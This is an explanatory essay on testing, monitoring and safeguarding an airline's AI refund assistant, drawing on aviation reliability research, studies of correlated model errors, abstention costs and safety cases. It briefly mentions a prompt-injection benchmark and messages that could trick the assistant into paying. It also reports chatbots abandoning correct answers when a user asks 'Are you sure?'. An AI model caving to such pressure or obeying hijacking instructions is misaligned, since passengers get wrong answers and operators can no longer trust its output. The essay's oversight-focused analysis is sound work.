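Engineers debated how much testing a failure rate requires long before chatbots existed, mostly for aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Its mean time to failure would have to be about 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take 1.1 million years on average with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

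The requirement of at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours is more reasonable than it sounds. By Littlewood and Strigini's figures, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

Finding and fixing bugs does not remove the need for long testing, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first and the rest are increasingly hard to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for another program and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take 340,000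 years.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives few inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same one-in-a-billion requirement falls to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. The refund assistant is closer to the exception because its target applies to each request, many copies can answer test questions at once, and one failure in 10,000 is a modest goal by aviation standards. Producing 30,000 answers takes little effort compared with judging them.

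The classic argument therefore leaves the airline's target within reach of testing, but it limits how much lower a failure rate testing can establish. To promise less than one harmful answer a year at 1,000 requests a day, the airline would need about 1.1 million tests without a harmful answer. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry in the early 1990s, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it was. The airline's target is also one failure in 10,000, but for a system whose designers cannot list its rules.

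### Using what is already known

The 3/n rule treats the assistant as if nobody knew anything about it before the test. Bayesian statistics offers a way to add earlier evidence. It starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as results come in. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model,

P(rate is above p after n clean tests) = e^(−(b + n)p)

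where b is the number of clean tests that the earlier evidence is worth. If b is 0, reaching 5% takes 30,000 tests, as before. If experience with a similar assistant is worth 10,000 tests, then 20,000 new ones are enough.

Setting b at 10,000 reduces the testing required only because it amounts to being 63% sure, before any testing, that the assistant already meets the target. Littlewood and Strigini accept such beliefs only with scientific support, and they show that even a perfect track record can support only limited confidence. A developer with ten successes in ten projects and no other evidence can claim only a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the next project will succeed, and even that assumes the new project resembles the old ones. Nobody has a good measure of resemblance for ordinary software, let alone for two versions of an LLM.

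Without prior evidence the model is sobering. After 30,000 clean requests, the chance that the next 30,000 will also be clean is only 50%.

Expert judgment is another possible source of prior evidence. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) look for cautious ways to use it. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that the assistant fails less than once in 10,000 requests. In the worst case, the assistant fails every time if she is wrong, so the chance of a failure on the next request could be as high as 5%. Combining her judgment with testing gives a much lower figure. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the same worst-case calculation gives about 1.2 failures in 10,000 requests, because a much higher rate would almost certainly have shown up. This improvement depends on whether the expert has good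 grounds for her 95% confidence.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) returned to the debate after 20 years. Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect still reject failure probabilities for design faults, while others had used the 1993 argument to defend certifying software on good practice alone. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both, because a calculation that shows how little anyone knows is useful for showing it, and good practice does not guarantee a particular failure rate. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can support, which depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. Faster computers have made far longer tests possible. The remaining doubt is whether the test judges each answer correctly, and for a language system that judgment is the least certain part of the test.

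An assistant that passed a sound test of this kind would have a known upper limit on its failure rate, and in that sense would no longer be experimental. The limit would apply only to the version, airline and mix of requests tested.

### Why several models fail together

Redundancy seems to offer a cheaper route. Suppose three models each misjudge whether a refund is due on 1% of requests, and the airline follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

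3p² − 2p³ = 0.0003

or three times in 10,000. With five such models the figure would be about one in 100,000. But if the errors are not independent, the rate for three models could be anything from 0 to 1.5%. It can exceed 1% because two wrong models are enough to outvote the third, even if each pair fails on different requests.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide whether radar echoes justify launching an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each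 program's 241 outputs for each input with those of a trusted version.

Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent (a figure implied by the paper's test statistic). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. Some students had made the same mistake without any contact. For example, some treated three points as lying on a line only when the angle between them was zero, forgetting 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem and did not claim that voting is useless.

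Shared mistakes partly explain why models fail on the same inputs, but failures would coincide even without them because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of refund questions, and on any given question neither model's result depends on the other's. If all questions are equally hard, both models fail on 0.01% of them. If all the failures come from the hardest 2% of questions, where each model is wrong half the time, both fail on 0.5% (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5), which is 50 times as many.

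In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting combinations produced a program that passed the entry test. These programs failed together on 429 inputs out of a million, compared with 115 expected. Most of the faulty programs made the same error, drawing a circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle containing them. Changing the tool or the language often made no difference.

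Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible trios. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the failures by individual programs, and much of the gain came from outvoting it. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average trio would have failed less than once in a million tests.

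Language models answering questions also share errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, a task closer to applying refund rules. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote beat the models' average of about 75%, but the comparison slightly disadvantages voting because weaker models had as many votes as strong ones. An airline that could already identify the best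 model would still have lost accuracy by combining it with the other 14 in a majority vote.

Panels of LLM judges have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent votes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that 16 votes from a single model were worth between 1.9 and 2.6 independent votes. This matches the formula for reworded questions with correlations of 0.34 to 0.51. By that formula, votes with a correlation of 0.4 are never worth more than 2.5 independent ones, however many there are, so even a unanimous panel can be much weaker evidence than its size suggests.

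Choosing dissimilar models reduces the overlap in their errors somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models wrote by testing how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by their answers. On ten unrelated benchmarks, the errors of the least similar pairs still overlapped more than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. If the airline adds a second model as a check, it should measure how often both models are wrong on its own refund questions and use that figure instead of multiplying their error rates. It would again need 30,000 tests to show that joint failures occur less than once in 10,000 requests.

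### What a robustness certificate covers

A mathematical proof can replace testing for some changes to an input. Certified robustness means a proof that a model's output will stay the same under every change of a specified kind, or will stay the same with a stated probability under random changes. One common method, randomized smoothing, runs the model on many altered copies of an input and combines the results. This method multiplies the computation needed, mostly suits tasks with a fixed list of answers, and can be no more accurate than the model is on altered text.

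Zhou and colleagues derived certificates for random damage that do not need these extra runs. In the simplest case, with probability at least 1 − φ, the damage moves one of the model's scores by less than

ε = C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ))

on all m inputs in a given set. C is the largest systematic shift that the damage causes, c is the most it can change any one of the n numbers that represent an input, and γ is the most the score can change per unit of change in the input. If the bound holds for the two leading answers and the first is ahead by more than 2ε, the damage cannot change the model's choice.

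The bound grows with the length of the input. A 50-token question with 4,096 numbers per token has n = 204,800. For 1,000 questions and φ = 5%, the second term is about 2,100 times cγ, so the certificate is useless unless small disturbances barely change the score. The team's experiments also covered only tasks where the first output token was the answer.

Even a strong certificate covers a narrow set of inputs. For a refund question of 100 letters, a guarantee against any one or two wrong letters covers about 3.1 million strings, all of them misspellings of that question. It does not cover the same question asked in other words, or a question from a passenger whose flight was moved instead of cancelled. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer will not change, so a wrong answer can be certified too.

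An airline that used a small open model to sort messages into categories such as "refund" and "baggage" could certify the sorting against typos and use its tests for other kinds of variation. It would still have to test the written answers about refunds by sampling real requests and judging the replies.

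## Checks, handovers and monitoring in an airline assistant

Testing can put an upper limit on how often an assistant fails, but an airline can also design the service so that the assistant has fewer ways to fail and each failure costs less. Suppose the hypothetical airline receives 10,000 requests a day, 1,000 of them about refunds. It first has to decide which failures it can tolerate, and how often:

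| Failure | Example | Highest tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | A link to the wrong web page | 1 in 100 requests |
| Small and easily corrected | The wrong fee for a second bag | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harmful | A wrong answer about whether a refund is due | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hard to undo | Cancelling a family's seats on a full flight | Never without a staff member's approval |

The last row needs no testing if the assistant has no tool that cancels seats.

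### Giving the model less to do

The airline can also exclude whole subjects from the assistant, such as medical questions and children travelling alone. It cannot rely on the model to recognize these limits. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes a study in which the Open Data Institute tested chatbots with more than 22,000 prompts about British public services and compared the answers with official sources. Many answers were correct, but the chatbots tried to answer every question and rarely indicated when they lacked the information. Ordinary software therefore has to sort the requests and send those on excluded subjects to staff.

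For the remaining subjects, lookups and fixed rules can replace most of the text that the model would otherwise generate. A refund request might go through four steps:

1. The LLM finds the booking reference in the message and picks the type of request from a list.
2. A program looks up whether the flight left, how late it was and whether the passenger boarded.
3. Another program applies the refund rules and calculates the amount.
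4. The result goes into a sentence that staff wrote in advance.

The model can still misread the message, but it cannot invent a rule or misstate a fee. The lookup also determines whether a flight counts as cancelled, because the flight database already distinguishes cancelled flights from moved ones.

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) reports a similar redesign. In the prototype, an LLM wrote complete summaries of industrial logs. All of them were valid JSON, a common data format, but none had the structure that other software needed. In the new version, a program builds each record from the original log, and the LLM only answers specific questions, such as which section an entry belongs in. Every output then had the right structure, but this measure doesn't cover content, so an entry in the wrong section would still pass.

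Entrepreneur's *The Test Every Business Should Run Before Letting AI Calculate Prices* recommends using a fixed program instead of a model when 100 identical requests must get 100 identical answers. The article comes from Omni Calculator, which offers a tool for this, but its evidence is relevant to refunds. In the company's tests of free chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude abandoned a correct answer 60–65% of the time when the user asked "Are you sure?" Passengers refused a refund are likely to ask that, and a rule written in code will still give the same result.

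In the article's main example, a BMW dealership's chatbot in Toronto offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his car. The figure was actually his loan balance, which the bot had been given by mistake. A calculator would not have prevented this error, so the airline has to test whether its lookups fetch the right field as well as whether the arithmetic is correct.

### Checks that withhold and checks that repair

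Developers often add layers of checks around a model. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* benchmarked six such layers in November 2026. Voting and self-correction, in which a model reviews its own output, did not recover accuracy and only withheld doubtful records. Deterministic checks beat paid models, and the quality of the first extraction step limited how much correct output the pipeline could deliver. InfoQ recommends tracking yield, roughly the share of all inputs that end in a correct and usable result, because a pipeline can raise its accuracy by delivering less.

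Voting corrects few errors, partly because models tend to make the same ones. In Manrique and colleagues' test of Colombian law, when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, when used as judges, made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Self-correction has a related weakness, because a model that misunderstood a question will often misunderstand it again. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. It suggests that the errors a strong model still makes are deeper and harder to fix, though it compared too few models to establish this.

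Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Queries to Insights*, partly agree with InfoQ. Their system turns questions about 4.4 million road crashes in Wisconsin into database queries. They tested several checks on 300 questions, using a 7-billion-parameter model to write the queries:

| Checks added | Correct (%) | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | – | – |
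| Fixed rules about the result | 81.0 | 1 | 0 |
| LLM judge | 80.7 | 2 | 2 |
| LLM judge, fixed rules and a vote among five queries | 75.0 | 6 | 23 |
| LLM judge with definitions of the data fields | 83.0 | 8 | 1 |
| The same, with the query's result used for the repair | 83.7 | 10 | 1 |

The version with voting did the most damage, but voting may not be the only cause because that version combined three checks. The last two versions did repair answers. In one case, the model had used the field for bicycles to answer a question about motorcycles, and the definitions exposed the mistake.

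In the same data, repairing rejected answers produced more correct answers than withholding them would have. Even with the definitions, the judge rejected only 24 of 55 wrong answers, and it also rejected 14 of 242 right ones. If the system had withheld these, 88% of the answers it delivered would have been correct, but the number of correct answers would have fallen from 242 to 228. Repair raised it to 251. This gain needs confirmation, because Zhu and colleagues designed the better versions after studying failures on the same 300 questions.

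Exact checks can recover correct answers that voting misses. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) had models propose several answers to questions, mostly about cause and effect, then compared picking the most common answer with checking each one symbolically. Checking raised accuracy by 14 to 27 points. The same problem can arise in rebooking. If three drafts propose three different valid itineraries and two propose the same full flight, the full flight wins the vote, but a program that checks for free seats would reject it.

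Voting can also work under favourable conditions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split a very long puzzle into its smallest possible steps, chose each step by voting among the model's repeated answers, and discarded outputs with a suspicious structure. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time and voting continues until one answer leads by five votes. If errors are independent, a step goes wrong about once in 10 billion times ((1/99)⁵). But each step of the puzzle was tiny and fully specified, unlike a vague message about a missed connection, which similar models may all misread in the same way.

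### The cost of abstention

Since most checks withhold answers, the airline has to decide how many requests its staff can take over. Suppose the assistant can either answer everything or answer only the 60% of requests on which it is most likely to be right:

| | Answers everything | Answers 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the assistant answers | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrong answers | 300 (3%) | 60 (1%) |
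| Correct answers | 9,700 | 5,940 |
| Requests passed to staff | 0 | 4,000 |

Abstention prevents 240 wrong answers a day, but it also withholds 3,760 correct ones. Staff handle about 17 requests for each error prevented. At five minutes per request, the handovers take 333 hours a day, or the work of nearly 50 people. If an hour of staff time costs €48, each handover costs €4 and each prevented error costs €67.

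Staff make mistakes too. If they get 2% of the 4,000 requests wrong, the daily total is 140 wrong answers instead of 60, and the cost of each prevented error rises to €100. If they get 6% wrong, the total is back to 300.

The right threshold also depends on the subject. Leaving staff errors aside, it is cheaper for the assistant to answer when

chance of error × cost of a wrong answer < cost of a handover

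If a wrong refund answer costs €200, the assistant should answer only when the chance of error is below 2%. If a wrong link costs €10, the assistant can answer when the chance of error is up to 40%. A single threshold for all subjects would send too many easy questions to staff, or too few refund questions.

All this requires a good estimate of the chance of error. If the airline chose the 4,000 requests at random, the assistant would still get 3% of the other 6,000 wrong, or 180. In the Princeton tests, the agents' stated confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. techtrenches.dev's *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can't Write a Sentence* describes more promising results from Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text. An engineer tested it on 1,105 cases from a benchmark of hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent, and counted only the answers with a certainty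 of at least 90%. These covered 41.1% of the cases and were all correct. However, 454 correct answers are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.7%, and at that coverage the airline's staff would have to handle the other 59% of requests.

*Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about undocumented databases. The LLM supplies evidence, but fixed thresholds determine whether the system answers, asks the user to confirm something or refuses. This makes its behaviour easier to audit, though not necessarily more accurate. Asking for confirmation would suit the airline well, because a passenger can answer "Did you travel on the delayed flight?" in a few seconds without staff help.

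### When staff approve drafts without reading them

To save time, the airline might show staff the assistant's withheld answers as drafts to approve or correct. About 240 of the 4,000 drafts would be wrong, and the benefit depends on how many of these staff notice:

| Wrong drafts that staff catch | Wrong drafts sent | Total wrong answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 60 |
| 90% | 24 | 84 |
| 50% | 120 | 180 |
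| 0% | 240 | 300 |

In the last row, the airline pays for 4,000 reviews a day and gets as many wrong answers as it would without them. Careless approval is understandable, because 94% of the drafts are right. The second International AI Safety Report notes that people tend to follow incorrect automated advice because they miss signs of error or think the system's judgment is better than their own.

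Airport security has a similar problem, since very few bags contain weapons. Some X-ray machines therefore insert pictures of weapons to keep screeners alert and measure how many they notice. The airline could add 40 drafts with known errors each day and block them from reaching passengers. If staff caught 20 of them, their catch rate would probably be between 35% and 65%. For large refunds, the airline could also require staff to record their own decision before seeing the draft, which is slower but prevents rubber-stamping.

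### Releasing the assistant in stages

The safest first stage is shadow mode, in which the assistant processes real requests but passengers see only the answers from staff. In 30 days, it would process 30,000 refund questions, enough to support the limit of one harmful answer in 10,000 if none of the assistant's answers is harmful. Each refund decision consists of a yes or no and an amount, so a program can compare the assistant's decisions with the staff's. If 3% differ, people have to judge 900 cases, which takes 75 hours instead of the 2,500 needed for all 30,000.

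This shortcut misses any mistake that the assistant and staff both make. A strike could also produce thousands of nearly identical questions, which amount to far fewer independent tests. Shadow mode cannot test whether the assistant asks the right follow-up questions, because passengers never see its replies.

Next, the assistant could draft replies for staff to approve, then answer 5% of refund questions on its own. If earlier tests had missed a fault that made one in 50 answers harmful, it would affect about one passenger a day at the 5% stage, compared with 20 after a full release. The assistant counts as experimental while staff must approve every reply. It can leave the experimental stage one subject at a time, as evidence for each accumulates.

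### Noticing when requests or answers change

A common way to detect a changed mix of requests is to sort them into categories and compare each category's current share, qᵢ, with its share during testing, pᵢ. Banks use the population stability index for this:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The index is 0 if nothing has changed, and by a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are unimportant. But in the previous section's example, where group bookings rose from 0.5% to 3% of requests and pushed the failure rate above the airline's limit, the index would be only 0.045.

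The airline should therefore also multiply each category's current share of messages by its measured failure rate and add the results. In the same example, that sum would exceed the limit and trigger an alarm. Because the method works only for known categories, a growing share of messages that fit none of them should also prompt a review.

Answers can get worse even when the requests stay the same. techtrenches.dev's *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* points out that monitoring software detects a model provider's outage easily but records a success when the provider returns a valid response with worse content. To catch this, the airline could send the assistant questions with known answers every hour and have staff audit a random sample of its replies.

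Suppose staff audit 200 of the 6,000 replies each day. At the normal error rate of 1%, they will find about two wrong replies a day. If the rate doubles, they will find about four, but the normal rate also produces four or more on one day in seven. Over a week, the expected totals are 14 at the normal rate and 28 at the doubled rate. An alarm set at 21 wrong replies a week would detect the change about 93% of the time and give a false alarm about one week in 20. This audit is far too small to detect changes in failures that occur once in 10,000 requests, so a program should also check every refund payment against the booking.

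### Updates and incidents

A more accurate model can still be wrong where the old one was right. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and an update raises its accuracy from 97% to 98%, cutting wrong answers from 300 to 200. All 200 could be new errors, perhaps concentrated on refunds, and the old tests would not show this. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) warns that newer models are not always more reliable and recommends regular retesting. Toloka's results with GPT-5.6 are consistent with that warning.

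The airline should therefore use a fixed version of the model where the provider allows it. InfoQ's *Engineering Around Non-Determinism* describes release gates that include tests against a fixed reference set, for a system that drafts reports of suspicious activity. Such tests catch known faults that return, but the airline needs fresh requests to estimate the new version's failure rate. If it runs the old and new versions on the same requests, staff only have to judge the cases where the refund decisions differ, because the number of errors cannot have changed where they match.

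A backup model needs the same tests, because if the assistant switches to another company's model during an outage, passengers in effect receive an update without notice. Princeton also recommends retesting at regular intervals, even when nobody has announced a change, since performance can decline unnoticed.

When something goes wrong, such as a refund paid twice, the airline should disable the payment tool, restore the previous version if an update caused the fault, and search its records for other cases. The search matters because passengers whom the assistant wrongly refused may not know they were owed anything. Princeton University recommends an incident reporting system, modelled on aviation's, that labels each incident as a failure of consistency, predictability or another dimension of reliability. The airline should then add the case to its reference set.

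### A safety case for the assistant

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways write them for regulators. Here, the main claim might be that the assistant can answer refund questions from individual passengers in English, and pay refunds of up to €100, within the airline's limits on harm. It depends on several smaller claims:

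| Claim | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded subjects go to staff | Tests with requests about each excluded subject | A new kind of request |
| Refund decisions follow the policy | A rule table vetted by staff, with tests of every rule | A change in the policy |
| The assistant rarely misreads a request | 30,000 requests in shadow mode without a harmful error | A model update or a different mix of requests |
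| Staff catch most wrong drafts | Results from drafts with known errors | A catch rate below 90% |
| A single failure does little damage | The €100 cap and a daily limit on total payments | A way to claim repeatedly |

The last column lists what the airline should monitor and which evidence it should renew after a change. The airline could check the second claim with a tool such as Amazon's ARc, but the case would then need evidence about ARc's errors.

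A system can have a safety case and still be unsafe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Someone who gains nothing from the assistant's release should therefore look for ways each claim in its safety case could be false.

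### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups. The article sets no numerical limit on failures.

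An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies that follow the official European standards will be presumed to comply with the duties those standards cover. But the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline, and the European Commission cited the delay when it proposed the postponement.

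The airline's assistant would probably not count as high-risk, because customer service is not on the list. It could count as high-risk if it inferred callers' emotions from their voices, since the list includes emotion recognition. Either way, the airline would have to tell passengers that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

Ordinary liability law probably matters more. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, which contradicted the airline's policy. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, so Princeton University overstates the ruling when it writes that the case established companies' legal responsibility for their agents' outputs. An airline would still be unwise to expect a better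 result elsewhere.

### Whether the precautions are worth their cost

For ordinary refunds, these precautions might cost an airline more than the failures they prevent. Suppose a less thoroughly tested assistant gives one harmful refund answer in 1,000, or one a day, at an average cost of €200. Reducing this to one in 10,000 would prevent about 330 harmful answers a year, saving about €66,000. But having staff judge 30,000 test answers costs €120,000, and updates would require more testing. The airline's limit also looks strict, because paying €4 to hand over any question with more than one chance in 10,000 of harm treats a harmful answer as if it cost €40,000.

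Shadow mode weakens the objection by cutting the 2,500 hours of judging to about 75, or €3,600. A more basic problem is that the airline counts only its own costs. When the assistant wrongly refuses a €200 refund, the passenger loses the money and the airline records a gain unless she complains. An average cost per failure also understates the risk from a faulty rule, which affects every passenger it applies to until somebody notices.

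The precautions should depend on how much harm the assistant can do and whether a person checks its work first. IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, also sets requirements according to risk. At its lowest level, a safety function that operates only occasionally must fail less than once in every ten times it is needed, and at its highest, less than once in 10,000. Princeton University likewise says the requirements for AI agents should rise with their autonomy.

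On this view, one harmful answer in 10,000 is too strict a limit for a €60 refund that staff can correct the next day. One in 1,000 would be reasonable, and supporting it takes 3,000 clean tests instead of 30,000. The stricter limit, or a staff member's approval, makes more sense for a family's €4,000 fare. Either makes even more sense for an assistant that can issue payments without a cap, because thousands of people could copy the first message that tricks it into paying.
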